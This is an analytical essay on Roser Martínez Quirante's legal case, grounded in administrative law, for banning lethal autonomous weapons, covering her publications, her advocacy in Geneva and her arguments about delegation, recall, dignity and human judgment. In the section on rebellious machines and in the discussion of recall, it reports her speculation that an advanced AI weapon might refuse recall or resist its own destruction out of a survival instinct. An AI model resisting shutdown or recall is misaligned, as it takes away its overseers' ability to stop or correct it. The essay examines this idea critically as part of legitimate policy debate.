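# Roser Martínez Quirante's legal case for banning lethal autonomous weapons

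## Who Martínez Quirante is and how she came to campaign for a ban

Roser Martínez Quirante teaches administrative law at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). She argues that a state may not give a machine the discretionary power to kill, meaning the power to decide whom to attack where the law leaves a choice. In her view, only people whom others can supervise, overrule and hold to account may exercise that power, so states should ban weapons that select and attack human beings on their own.

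The legal case against autonomous weapons usually starts from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Martínez Quirante uses that law too, but her own contribution comes from administrative law, which governs how public bodies receive their powers, how they use them and how courts check them afterwards.

She has been a professor of administrative law since 2002, according to *Roser Martínez Quirante*, her profile page at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). She has also taught at UAB's School of Prevention and Integral Security since it opened, and her courses there include the regulation of firearms in the United States and Europe. Her first book on weapons was about guns, *Armas: ¿libertad americana o prevención europea?* ("Weapons: American Freedom or European Prevention?", 2002). She took part in a Spanish Senate commission that studied arms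 and violence on both continents with a view to reform in Spain, and in 2015 she wrote an article on American guns for the periodical *Ahora*, titled "Sangre y Negocio" ("Blood and Business"). She took a similar view of banking in 2012, when she and two colleagues traced the financial crisis to the deregulation of American administrative law.

One of those colleagues was Manuel Ballbé (1951–2020), the administrative lawyer who founded the School. Martinez Quirante and Padrós Reig (2022), in *Nota de los editores*, call him their common teacher. Ballbé wanted the study of security to move from public order to what the United Nations calls human security, the protection of people against serious risks of every kind, including those from food, pollution and technology. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez (2018), in *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas*, thank him for finding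 many of the works they rely on. His influence shows in how they treat an autonomous weapon as something to inspect or forbid before it does harm, much as a regulator treats a reactor.

Martínez Quirante also draws directly on her work on gun law. In the last pages of her chapter on the law, she contrasts European states, which grew by concentrating weapons in the hands of professional armies and police, with the United States, which began with armed citizens. She then warns about armed drones in private hands, a worry few other campaigners have made so central.

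### Autonomous weapons and human control

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS; in Spanish, SAAL) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This includes a machine that searches an area and strikes whatever its software classifies as an enemy, but not a drone that a distant pilot steers and fires. States have never agreed on a wording, and counts of these weapons vary with the definition used. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez cite one count of about 130 autonomous systems worldwide, another of 256 and others close to 300, and some of these totals include weapons under human supervision.

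The two authors reserve the word "lethal" for systems that can attack people, and class missile shields as merely autonomous because they are defensive. They put little trust in this distinction, writing that states' claims that their research is defensive look like a subterfuge.

Much of the dispute is about *meaningful human control*, the standard that a person must make, or be able to stop, the critical decisions in an attack. Its exact content is unsettled. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who wrote the prologue to the 2018 book, explains that promising "a human in the loop" isn't enough, because the phrase could cover someone who programs the mission or presses the button that starts it without ever looking at the target. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez call for control both before an attack, through binding legal and technical protocols that the system cannot ignore, and during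 it, through a human operator who is in charge.

### ICRAC, Stop Killer Robots and the Geneva talks

Sharkey founded ICRAC in 2009 with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. Their combined expertise spanned robotics, physics, bioethics and philosophy. ICRAC describes itself as a non-governmental organisation of experts, and its expertise now also includes international law and arms control. It has no official standing among governments, which matters for a claim Martínez Quirante makes about her own role.

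The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots grew out of a meeting of non-governmental organisations in New York in October 2012, held on the anniversary of the landmine ban. Seven groups, including Human Rights Watch, the Nobel Women's Initiative and ICRAC, led it at the start and launched it in London in April 2013. Sharkey writes that more than seventy organisations had joined by 2018. The campaign wants a treaty that bans fully autonomous weapons in advance, as states did with blinding lasers.

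That laser ban belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that is the campaign's main forum. The CCW works through protocols, each of which prohibits or restricts one kind of weapon, such as mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, or fragments that doctors cannot detect in the body. States can add a protocol to regulate a new weapon. But any member can veto it, as Sharkey points out, and the convention has no mechanism for checking that its members comply. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is open to all the states in the convention, and outside organisations attend its sessions as non-members.

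### The 2018 book and what followed it

*Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* came out in September 2018 from the Asturian publisher Trea. Martínez Quirante wrote it with Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez, who holds a doctorate in human security and teaches at the same School. They wrote some of it together and some separately, though later writers tend to cite it as one voice. The joint parts are the introduction, the first of the three chapters (on the political and technical context) and the epilogue, which sets out their proposals. Rodríguez Álvarez alone wrote the second chapter, a long view of technology and society that starts with fire and stone tools. The third chapter, on the law, is Martínez Quirante's alone, and in it she gives the full legal version of the argument about delegating the power to kill.

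The division affects which claims one can attribute to her. The Martens clause, for example, is an old treaty provision that invokes humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule of war applies. Rodríguez Álvarez takes a sceptical view of it in the second chapter, calling it no more than a general declaration of humanitarian principles. Martínez Quirante says in the third chapter that supporters of a ban need to strengthen the clause, which is compatible with his view.

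Sharkey's prologue is more guarded than the chapters that follow. His main legal point is that nobody can guarantee, for the foreseeable future, that such weapons will comply with international humanitarian law, because nobody knows how to build one that would. In the English edition, he allows an exception for some very narrow circumstances, such as sending an autonomous drone to fixed coordinates in place of a cruise missile.

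The authors' most visible novelty is the term "LIWS", or *lethal independent weapons systems*, for a future weapon with general artificial intelligence that could escape its makers' control. They argue that "autonomous" plays down the danger. They say an independent weapon moves to places of its own choosing, selects and fires on targets, and creates or changes its own objectives. They grant that engineers had built no such weapon by 2018.

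The distinction is useful, but they don't keep to it. In the first chapter they apply the new label to weapons with strong AI or without meaningful human control, which are two very different criteria. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to hit, can operate without a human but has no general intelligence. Martínez Quirante herself mentions that such munitions were on show at arms fairs in Paris and Abu Dhabi in 2018.

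The authors make a larger mistake in the introduction, where they call a Saudi drone, the SAQR1, a true LAWS and blame it for the strike of 9 August 2018 that killed dozens of children on a bus in Yemen. They say the drone can carry laser-guided bombs but give no evidence that it selected the bus as a target. Some thirty-five pages later, they write that every system developed so far depends, or should depend, on human supervision or judgment in at least one critical phase. As a result, it is unclear in more than one place whether the legal argument concerns existing weapons or ones that might be developed.

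An English version, *Towards a New AI Race*, followed within a year. Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2019) divided the work as before, but her chapter gained sections on whistleblowers, data companies and the presence of women in disarmament negotiations. The part on privately owned drones grew most, from the last few pages of the Spanish chapter to some seventeen pages, over a third of the English one.

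Her later texts mostly make the same case to new readers. *El lado oscuro de la Inteligencia artificial*, a May 2020 article she wrote with Rodríguez for the journal *IDEES*, begins with three myths about AI (that it can be moral, that it is fairer than people, that it is more reliable) and ends with lethal drones small enough for a pocket. The myths come largely from Rodríguez Álvarez's chapter in the English book. The article is looser on human control than the 2018 text. It refers to prior control in at least some critical phases, such as selecting targets or cancelling an order. A weapon could meet that standard and still fail the 2018 one, which also required an operator during the attack.

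Martínez Quirante published two book chapters in 2021. *Ante el abismo de la inteligencia Artificial*, written with Rodríguez Álvarez, returns to the missing definition and to the risk that terrorists, hackers or ordinary citizens might acquire the technology. She wrote the other alone for a Mexican collection, *Digitalización de la guerra, lo humano, el arte y los espacios urbanos* (González López, Hernández Mar and Rozga Luter, 2021). Her chapter's title presents autonomous weapons as a new "flight from administrative law", a phrase Spanish lawyers use for public bodies that take on private-law forms and so escape public-law controls. It sums up her objection better than "killer robots" does. Rodríguez Álvarez has a separate chapter in the same collection that approaches AI from anarchism, so the co-authors evidently don't share a whole political theory.

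### What she did in Geneva and Madrid

In her chapter of the 2018 book, Martínez Quirante writes that she and her co-author are members of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts because they belong to ICRAC. That overstates their role. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation & Twitter Handles* (2017), the list for the group's first session, names neither of them. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2018), for the session of 9–13 April 2018, lists both under ICRAC, with Sharkey, Asaro and three others. They went as delegates of a non-governmental organisation within the campaign's delegation, so they could argue and lobby but had no part in the decisions, which belong to states.

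The lists also suggest that Martínez Quirante became involved quickly. The campaign did not list her at one session, but within about ten months she had joined the delegation and published a book on the subject. Before the end of the year she was speaking for ICRAC at the meetings.

Martínez Quirante delivered ICRAC's statement in Spanish on 22 November 2018, at the annual meeting of the CCW's member states. The date comes from Reaching Critical Will's archive of the speeches, *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2018). ICRAC (2018) warned that the weapons could not guarantee compliance with the law of war, that no machine could recognise a human being as having dignity, and that the weapons' spread would make conflict more likely and harder to control. It asked for a preventive ban under the precautionary principle, which allows restrictions when risks are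 grave, even before anyone has proved the harm.

Some of the statement's wording is close to her chapter's. In both, she refuses to give the technology a "blank check" and says that a machine processes a person only as bits or bytes of information. She may well have helped to draft the statement. But it presents ICRAC's general case to the governments she wanted to persuade, and leaves out the argument that sets her apart, about administrative powers and who may delegate them.

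On 11 March 2019, ICRAC and four Spanish peace organisations, including the Centre Delàs and FundiPau, presented the Stop Killer Robots campaign at the Círculo de Bellas Artes in Madrid. ICRAC's programme, *Presentación de la Campaña Stop Killer Robots*, lists her and Rodríguez Álvarez first, with half an hour for their book, followed by the campaign presentation and an open discussion on the challenges of AI. Rodríguez Álvarez was the contact for the event and posted the announcement on ICRAC's site, so he seems to have done more of the organising than she did.

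After Ballbé's death in 2020, former students set up the Manuel Ballbé Chair in Human Security and Global Law at UAB with money from the security company Securitas. By 2022 Martínez Quirante was its executive director, and that year she and Carlos Padrós Reig launched its journal. Their opening note lists technology among the risks the journal will study but does not mention autonomous weapons. Rodríguez Álvarez has recently been more visible in Geneva than she has. The chair took part through ICRAC when the Group of Governmental Experts met from 2 to 6 March 2026. UAB's *The Faculty of Law participates in the CCW GGE sessions in Geneva* (2026) names him, as an "accredited academic observer", and a doctoral candidate, Abdulkarim Baybah, but does not name her.

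## Why she says the power to kill cannot be delegated to a machine

Public bodies hand work to one another all the time. A minister can let a director general sign permits, and the law tolerates this because the minister can end the arrangement tomorrow, or take back one difficult file today. Martínez Quirante asks what becomes of those safeguards when the work is killing and the recipient is a weapon. Her answer lies scattered over some twenty pages of her chapter in the 2018 book by Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez. In order, the steps are:

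1. Only the state may legitimately use force, and it does so through police and military personnel who answer to the government.
2. Using lethal force is a discretionary power, because the law often leaves a choice about whether to act, how, and against whom.
3. Whoever exercises discretion must have reasons that rest on facts, and a court must be able to check them.
4. Whoever delegates a power must be able to revoke the delegation at any time, and to take over a single case by avocation (a higher body's taking of a case that another body would normally decide).
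5. A fully autonomous weapon may allow neither review nor recall.
6. So the state may not give such a weapon the power to kill.

### The law behind the steps

In the abstract of *La nueva huida del derecho administrativo a través de la Inteligencia Artificial*, the manuscript of her 2021 chapter, Martínez Quirante goes directly from the state's monopoly of force to the conclusion that autonomous weapons contradict administrative law. The monopoly does little to support that conclusion by itself, because an army that owns an autonomous weapon still holds the monopoly, just as it does when it owns a tank. Her argument therefore depends on the steps that connect the monopoly to the conclusion.

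Discretion is the most important part of Martínez Quirante's argument. A speed camera applies a rule that drivers over the limit are fined, but a police commander facing a riot has discretion, because the law permits several responses, including waiting. She stresses that choosing among them takes will as well as knowledge, since the choice depends partly on politics and timing. She says that selecting targets in an armed conflict is often this kind of choice, and so is deciding whether to intervene at all. If she is right, better sensors won't solve the problem, because they would only supply more facts, and facts alone don't settle the choice.

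To support the duty to give reasons, she quotes a Spanish Supreme Court judgment of 6 May 1992, in which the court justifies discretion only on the presumption that the administration has used it rationally. Officials may not act capriciously or arbitrarily, or use the power for an improper purpose, and they must base the decision on proven facts assessed in prior reports. She also notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised the president to use all necessary force against those responsible, but the US Supreme Court still reviewed the Bush administration's military conduct abroad. She argues that if courts can check such a broad power, they must be able to check a machine.

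She also writes, however, that a judge cannot review a discretionary decision beyond its legal limits, because there is no legal standard for the political part. This restriction applies even when people make the decision, and courts very rarely review wartime targeting decisions at all. Her argument therefore supports only the more modest claim that a human official can state the facts and reasons behind a choice, which gives a court something to examine.

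The rule on recall comes from Spain's Law 40/2015 on the public sector. Article 9 lets the body that conferred a delegation revoke it at any time. Article 10 covers avocation separately, though Martínez Quirante treats the two as one. She imagines two ways a weapon could defeat these rules. Officers might be unable to reprogram it or call it back when the political situation changes, or it might be intelligent enough to refuse. These claims are very different, and the first supports her argument much better.

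Her American version of the rule doesn't work. She treats federal pre-emption as a kind of avocation (a superior's power to take back a delegated decision), and concludes that fully autonomous weapons would breach the US Constitution because the federal government could not use that power against them. But pre-emption settles conflicts between federal and state law, and has no bearing on whether an officer can switch off a federal weapon.

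Her argument from Spanish history is stronger. In the nineteenth century, even in democratic periods, neither government nor parliament could control the budgets of the army and the militarised police, or their decisions to intervene. During the transition to democracy after Franco, Spaniards came to accept that a state is democratic only if it has ended this military autonomy. She reasons that a democracy that cannot tolerate autonomous generals can tolerate autonomous weapons even less. The analogy depends on two senses of "autonomous", since the generals had political ambitions and a munition without a radio link has none. But it explains why recall matters so much to her. She sees a weapon that cannot be stopped as a constitutional problem because elected civilians cannot control it.

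In the published version of her 2021 chapter, in the collection by González López and colleagues, she relies on Aurelio Guaita, a specialist in military law who wrote in 1960 that discretion is much more pronounced in military than in civil administration. She uses him to show how discretionary the power to kill is and how heavily armies depend on hierarchy. But Guaita was writing under a dictatorship, and the discretion he describes is close to the military autonomy that she credits the transition with ending. His work supports her claim that the power is discretionary, but it does not support her claim that courts must be able to review it.

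### Where the legal problem begins

The 2021 chapter also narrows the definition of an autonomous weapon to one that attacks targets meeting predefined parameters and that nobody can stop after activation. She classifies real weapons by the human's role, using a scale from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology.

| Role | What the person does | Her example |
|---|---|---|
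| Essential operator | Verifies the target and authorises the attack; the weapon cannot fire otherwise | Mantis, a German air-defence gun |
| Fail-safe | Sets which threats to attack or ignore, watches, and can cancel | Phalanx, a ship's gun |
| Moral agent | Decides only to activate the weapon, and has no contact with it afterwards | Harpy, a loitering munition |
| Spectator | Nothing; the weapon can change its own objectives | None |

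"Moral agent" is an odd name for someone who does so little. Her list of the weapon's abilities in the "spectator" row repeats, almost word for word, the 2018 book's list for its hypothetical independent weapon.

Martínez Quirante argues that the legal problem begins when the human acts as a fail-safe or moral agent and the decision involves some discretion, meaning that the machine chooses among several valid solutions. When the human is a mere spectator, she thinks the survival of society is at stake as well as the law. Discretion matters more than the human's role, because a weapon that has it can raise her objection even with a supervisor watching, while an unsupervised weapon that only applies a rule might not.

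Defenders of these weapons could argue that if predefined parameters fix the result, officers exercised their discretion when they wrote the parameters, and the weapon merely carries out their decision. Martínez Quirante cites work by Andrés Boix Palop, a Spanish administrative lawyer, that offers a reply, though she doesn't present it as one. Boix Palop holds that the algorithms public authorities use to make decisions are in effect regulations, because they fix in advance how the authority will act. She concludes that they need the guarantees of a regulation, which she lists as being unalterable, public and open to challenge. A weapon that learns has none of these guarantees, because its program changes with the data it takes in, nobody can decipher how it reaches a result, and the people it targets cannot appeal.

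"Unalterable" is too strong, since governments often amend regulations, but someone has to adopt each change. Law 40/2015 helps her more than she notices, because article 9 forbids public bodies to delegate the making of general regulations. If Boix Palop is right, a weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules is making regulations, a task no Spanish authority may delegate. Publicity is harder to insist on, because armies also keep rules of engagement secret when soldiers apply them, since an enemy could exploit them. The complaint about self-modification doesn't apply to a weapon with a fixed, simple program.

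She takes her standard for acceptable automation from Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who wrote in 2017 about algorithms in US government agencies. By her account, they say US courts have let agencies delegate to private parties that only advise. Similarly, an agency may use an algorithm as long as people can at any moment reject the rule it selects, change its specifications or disconnect it. Delegation would be open to objection if officials lost meaningful control over systems that work at high speed. Martínez Quirante accepts this reasoning for much of government, citing the traffic lights that Los Angeles adjusts by algorithm, but not for decisions that call for intuitive judgment.

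Coglianese and Lehr had regulation in mind, where an official who dislikes a result can often undo it afterward. A killing cannot be undone, so their test is stricter in war, where the chance to intervene has to come before the strike.

### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

Warships carry the Phalanx to shoot down incoming missiles, and in automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires on them by itself. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that dives into air-defence radars. Martínez Quirante mistakenly writes that the Harpy can identify people and attack those it classifies as combatants. It homes in on radar signals, so it may kill a radar's crew without recognising them. The 2018 book correctly lists it among anti-radiation systems.

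The Phalanx and the Harpy both belong to a state's armed forces, so neither breaks the state's monopoly of force. They differ first in how discretion is exercised. Once a captain switches the Phalanx to automatic, it only has to determine whether a fast-moving object is about to hit the ship. According to a footnote in the 2018 book, European Union law lets institutions delegate technical discretion but not political discretion, and the decision to stop a missile is mostly technical. With the Harpy, an officer chooses the area and the time of launch, but which radar it hits depends on which one happens to transmit. Whether the attack does excessive harm depends on who is nearby at that moment, which somebody should weigh but nobody does.

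The two cases also differ when someone reviews them afterward. The captain can explain why the gun was on and why nobody stopped it. The officer who launched the Harpy can explain the launch, but not why it struck that particular radar with those people beside it.

Suppose that a ceasefire takes effect ten minutes after the launch. The ship's operator halts the Phalanx. According to Martínez Quirante, the officer who launched the Harpy has no link to it and can neither revoke the order nor take the case back. The Harpy therefore fails her test, while the Phalanx passes.

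A simple radar seeker and the lack of a radio link are enough for the Harpy to fail her test, even without general intelligence. Her case is therefore stronger than her warnings about superior machines suggest, but it also applies to weapons that armies have owned for decades.

### Delegate or tool?

The following objections come from comparing her argument with Spanish law and her own texts, not from published critics. The most basic is that using a weapon isn't delegation, because Article 9 concerns delegation from one public body to another and a weapon is not a public body. Administrative lawyers classify software differently. Cerrillo Martínez (2026), in *Actuació automatitzada, robotitzada i intel·ligent*, describes technology as one of the means by which an administration does its work, and automation as using it to act without a person's direct intervention. One of his examples is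 the Spanish state's centre for traffic offences, which has automatically processed more than twenty million speeding reports. Nobody thinks the state has delegated its power to punish to a camera. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 instead requires the administration to name in advance the body that supervises an automated system and the one that answers for it on appeal.

Martínez Quirante is aware of the difficulty and writes that autonomous weapons blur the line between delegating a power and ordering a physical act. That is more an assertion than an argument, but a better reply is available to her. If the weapon is only a tool, the state is the author of every killing, and some official must have exercised the discretion. But when an officer launches a weapon that selects its target an hour later, no official has exercised it. The fault is then abdication, and article 8 of the same law forbids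 public bodies to renounce their powers. The "flight" in the title of her 2021 chapter fits this reading well. *Ante el abismo del Armamento Autónomo*, a later chapter she wrote with Rodríguez Álvarez for a collection on AI and defence, even mentions *dejación de funciones*, the neglect of official duties. With this argument, she could reach the same conclusion without treating a machine as a delegate.

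She and Rodríguez Álvarez also claim too much when they still call the power to kill "non-delegable" in that chapter. Governments delegate it every day, through generals and captains down to a soldier at a checkpoint. Nor can headquarters always recall people, since a submarine crew may be out of radio contact for days. Unlike a machine, the crew's members can judge a situation and answer for what they do, so her argument here depends on separate claims about human judgment and responsibility. Revocation itself does differ between soldiers and machines. When superiors withdraw a soldier's authority, they change what the soldier may lawfully do, and the soldier can obey, but withdrawing a machine's authority has no effect unless a switch works.

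Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet few people would call firing one an unlawful delegation, because the gunner has already chosen the target and the shell lands soon afterwards. So the inability to stop a weapon can't be the whole test of unlawful delegation. The test should be whether the choice of victim is still open after the last moment at which anyone can intervene. The shell passes this test, but the Harpy fails it, and so does a landmine, which can wait for years and explode under whoever steps on it. This result suits Martínez Quirante for anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned by treaty. But sea mines and anti-vehicle mines also fail, and armed forces may lawfully use them within limits. She would have to condemn those too, or say how far the choice of victim may be left open.

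Martínez Quirante's texts differ on whether an abort button would be enough. In the abstract of the manuscript, she asks for human judgment in at least some critical phases and gives cancelling the order as an example, which a button would allow. In the body of the chapter, she says that control should exist at the strategic, operational and tactical levels, with communication in both directions. In the later chapter, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez place at the far end of the range those systems that a person can only abort, and they warn of automation bias, the human tendency to accept a computer's judgment. That warning is sound, because an operator with a few seconds to overrule a machine may be unable to use the veto in practice. The doubt that Coglianese and Lehr raise about high-speed systems therefore applies even to the Phalanx.

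Relying on two-way communication is a military weakness because enemies jam radio links. Martínez Quirante herself lists the ability to strike after losing contact among the advantages that supporters claim for autonomous weapons. Designers could meet her test with a weapon that breaks off its attack whenever the link fails, but an enemy could then stop the weapon by jamming it, and many armies will not accept that.

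### Rebellious machines and the Yemen bus

In 2018 Martínez Quirante argued that much of the danger was that machines might disobey. She wrote that an intelligence superior to ours might not accept the loss of its powers, and that an instinct for survival might prevent it from destroying itself. In the later chapter, she and Rodríguez Álvarez insist that AI is a simulation and not real intelligence or synthetic life. They add that the "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass people, doesn't fit material reality. Yet they still list self-determination among the abilities of autonomous weapons, and they still close by warning that such systems may evolve in unpredictable ways.

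The two positions are less contradictory than they look. A software fault or a badly specified goal could make a system ignore a stop command even if it isn't conscious. The later chapter rules out a survival instinct, but her legal argument doesn't need one. Operators already can't recall a weapon once they lose the link to it, and an indecipherable program is already hard to review. The chapter does undermine the separate category of "independent" weapons, which depends on the kind of general intelligence it treats as science fiction.

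Her evidence also relies too much on dramatic cases. Public reporting contradicts the 2018 book's claim that an autonomous Saudi drone carried out the Yemen bus strike. CNN reported in August 2018, the month of the attack, that munitions experts had identified the weapon as an American-made laser-guided bomb. On 1 September, investigators for the Saudi-led coalition said the attack was based on intelligence that leaders of the rebel Houthi movement were aboard, which means that people chose the bus as a target. Her 2021 chapter still cites Yemen, Iraq and Pakistan as examples of how tragic an algorithm's decision can be, but she doesn't show that an algorithm made the decision in any of them. In Pakistan, remote pilots flew the American drones that carried out the strikes.

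The coalition's investigators also criticised delays in carrying out the attack on the bus and in receiving an order not to strike. She doesn't mention these delays, but they bear on her argument. Somebody apparently tried to revoke the decision, and the order came too late even though people were in charge throughout.

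## Her arguments from dignity, human judgment and responsibility

Armed forces cannot always recall their own crews, so Martínez Quirante has to show that people bring something to a decision to kill that an autonomous weapon lacks. In her chapter of her 2018 book with Rodríguez Álvarez, she argues that only a person can respect the victim's dignity, judge the particular case and answer for the result.

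### Dignity and the hijacked airliners

She starts from the American philosopher of technology Patrick Lin, who describes the right to life in war as a right not to be killed arbitrarily, inexplicably, inhumanely or as collateral damage, and therefore as in some way a right to dignity. She ranks dignity above life, because a state may sometimes take a life lawfully but must still do it with dignity. Including collateral damage goes too far, because the law of war permits an attack that will kill civilians if the expected deaths are not excessive relative to the military gain. She relies on that rule herself later in the chapter.

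She relies on German constitutional law. Article 1 of Germany's constitution makes dignity inviolable, whereas article 2 lets the law limit the right to life. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to crash into people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The judges reasoned that the passengers and crew were trapped and could not change what happened to them, so killing them to save others would treat them as "mere objects" of the state's rescue operation. They rejected the argument that these people were doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it is left, and the idea that hostages become part of the weapon.

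Martínez Quirante follows Lin in reading the ruling as a rejection of ethics "only by numbers". She argues that an autonomous weapon registers a person as an object or, worse, as bytes of information, and that the court held that a civilised society cannot treat people that way. She also cites Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations. He drew on Kant to argue that everyone must be treated as a unique and complete human being, above all when their life is at stake, and that someone facing a machine cannot appeal to the humanity of their killer.

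The ruling doesn't support her as much as she thinks. Under the German act, the order to shoot had to come from the defence minister or a deputy, so a human would have considered each case, and the judges still found a violation of dignity. They objected to the deliberate killing of innocent people, and who or what made the decision played no part in their reasoning.

They also limited what they decided. They were considering military deployments "outside of a state of war". And they held that shooting down a plane would not violate anyone's dignity if it was unmanned or carried only attackers. Attackers choose what they do, so the state treats them as responsible people when it holds them to the consequences. An enemy soldier is not a criminal, but in this respect resembles the attacker more than the passenger. (The whole provision fell in any case, because the federal government had no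 power to enact it, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006) explains.)

The passage on attackers contains a better argument for her than the one she uses. The judges accepted the killing of attackers partly because attackers can save themselves by turning away or landing after a warning shot. That safeguard works only if whoever is about to fire can recognise that someone is giving up. She cites a similar rule in the law of war, which forbids attacking anyone who is surrendering or already out of the fight. Heyns describes a victim who cannot appeal, and the legal counterpart is a soldier whose surrender a machine fails to notice. But this argument would not work against a machine that recognised surrender reliably.

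A harder objection is that a gunner firing at a target twenty kilometres away can't hear an appeal either. Martínez Quirante answers that only a human decision fully recognises the value of a life, even at a distance. Yet she concedes that autonomous systems under human control have already dehumanised war. If so, the loss of dignity is a matter of degree, and she needs to explain why the law should draw an absolute line at the last human decision.

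The argument is more persuasive away from the battlefield. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, places the threat to dignity and the right to life in uses outside armed conflict, such as policing. Martínez Quirante shares that concern, writing that the power to decide that the enemy is inside the state, and to kill on that basis, is too great to give to artificial beings. The German ruling concerned a government using its armed forces in peacetime, so it fits that situation much better than a war.

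### The Martens clause

A German ruling does not bind other countries' armies, so Martínez Quirante uses the Martens clause, the 1899 provision on humanity and the public conscience, to bring dignity into the law that governs all armies.

Rodríguez Álvarez is sceptical of the clause partly because of how judges have used it. He lists decisions that considered it, from a Norwegian war-crimes case in 1946 to a German one in 2004, including the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. He says the judges did not recognise the laws of humanity or the public conscience as new and independent rights in any of them. He also cites Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, who considers "public conscience" too ambiguous and too easy to manipulate. On this view, lawyers can use the clause to interpret existing rules but not to create new ones.

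Martínez Quirante doesn't dispute any of this. She thinks fear of a dystopian future is a legitimate reason for a ban or a moratorium, but that supporters of such a measure must first strengthen both the clause and the notion of dignity. She repeats the point almost word for word in her 2021 chapter, but she doesn't say how to do this in either text. States could agree that the public conscience forbids these weapons, but such an agreement would be close to the treaty she wants, so the clause cannot oblige them to sign one.

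The two authors are less cautious in the epilogue. They introduce their proposals by citing *Heed the Call*, a report that Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published in August 2018. According to *Reviewing the Record* (2019), Human Rights Watch's summary of its work on the subject, *Heed the Call* demonstrates that fully autonomous weapons violate the Martens clause. Rodríguez Álvarez had argued about fifty pages earlier that the clause cannot support that conclusion.

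### Human judgment and robots without fear

Martínez Quirante's second argument is that killing can be justified only if it is not arbitrary. She says this requires an informed decision and human judgment, because only people can weigh proportionality, feel compassion or choose a less harmful method. She concludes that attacks by autonomous weapons are illegitimate under *ius cogens*, the small set of international rules from which no state may depart.

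Martínez Quirante builds a requirement for human judgment into her definition of arbitrary killing without showing that the law already requires a human decision. Human Rights Watch also warns that these weapons may kill arbitrarily, but its test doesn't mention who decides. Force must be necessary to protect life, a last resort and proportionate to the threat. That is a standard for policing. For war, the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. By that standard, a machine that hit only lawful targets would not kill arbitrarily, though soldiers can.

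She supports her argument for human judgment by appealing to intuition. She observes that the law never lists intuition among the qualities an official needs to exercise discretion, perhaps because lawmakers assumed officials would be human. She concludes from the psychological literature that intuition is fast and unconscious, draws on experience and emotion, and leaves room for creativity. Machines can copy its results, she says, but cannot have the experience behind it. She quotes the neuroscientist Giacomo Rizzolatti, who discovered mirror neurons, as saying that robots can imitate but not feel.

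Even if Martínez Quirante is right that machines cannot have intuitions, it doesn't follow that decisions based on intuition are better. She herself reports the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people should not always trust their intuitions. In a 2009 paper that she also cites, Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people have had a chance to learn from their mistakes. Combat often meets neither condition. For example, an officer who has misidentified civilians from the air may never find out.

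Martínez Quirante also draws on historical examples of restraint in war. During the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches settled into periods of truce and low killing without orders. She takes this example from *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and argues that such restraint depended on contact between human beings. She also mentions the medieval Truce of God, which she credits with protecting priests, women and the young. Her last example is the people who refused to press the button at critical moments. She names none of them, but the usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

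Axelrod, however, attributed the truces to self-interest rather than compassion. The same units faced each other for weeks and each could retaliate, so both benefited from restraint. His book also describes computer tournaments in which one of the simplest programs did best by cooperating first and then copying its opponent's last move, which shows that reciprocity does not require feeling.

The soldiers defied their superiors, which a program would not do. Commanders disliked the truces and ordered raids to break them up. The soldiers' defiance makes the example stronger than she realises, but also awkward for her, because in her argument about delegation she treats a disobedient weapon as one of the greatest dangers. She can hold both views if she distinguishes a refusal from a failure to obey, since a soldier who refuses can give reasons for a court to judge.

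Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sees human emotion mainly as a cause of war crimes. In a passage Martínez Quirante quotes secondhand from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, he argues that designers could build robots that accept greater risks than soldiers, carry the best sensors, and have none of the fear, anger or prejudice that lead people to act immorally. Such robots might even reliably distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. The point about risk is the most important because a robot has no life to protect and can hold its fire until the situation is clear, while a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot first.

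Martínez Quirante accepts that these advantages are real and adds a financial one, comparing the $850,000 the Pentagon spent to keep a soldier in Afghanistan for a year with $230,000 for a TALON robot. The TALON is remote-controlled, so that saving doesn't depend on autonomy. Her practical reply is that the legality of a target often depends on political context. A weapon would have to recognise when civilian losses would be excessive, when force was needlessly destructive and when someone wanted to surrender, and in 2018 she considered this impossible. In 2021 she added that algorithms reproduce the biases of the people who build them. Both replies depend on the state of the technology, whereas Arkin was writing about what robots could become.

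She also argues that states should ban lethal autonomous weapons even if technical progress made the weapons produce better results or behave like human beings.

If soldiers would kill a hundred civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill sixty, forty more people would die under a ban, and their dignity counts too. The German judges refused to let the state deliberately kill a few innocent people to save many, but an army that chooses the more accurate weapon isn't sacrificing anyone.

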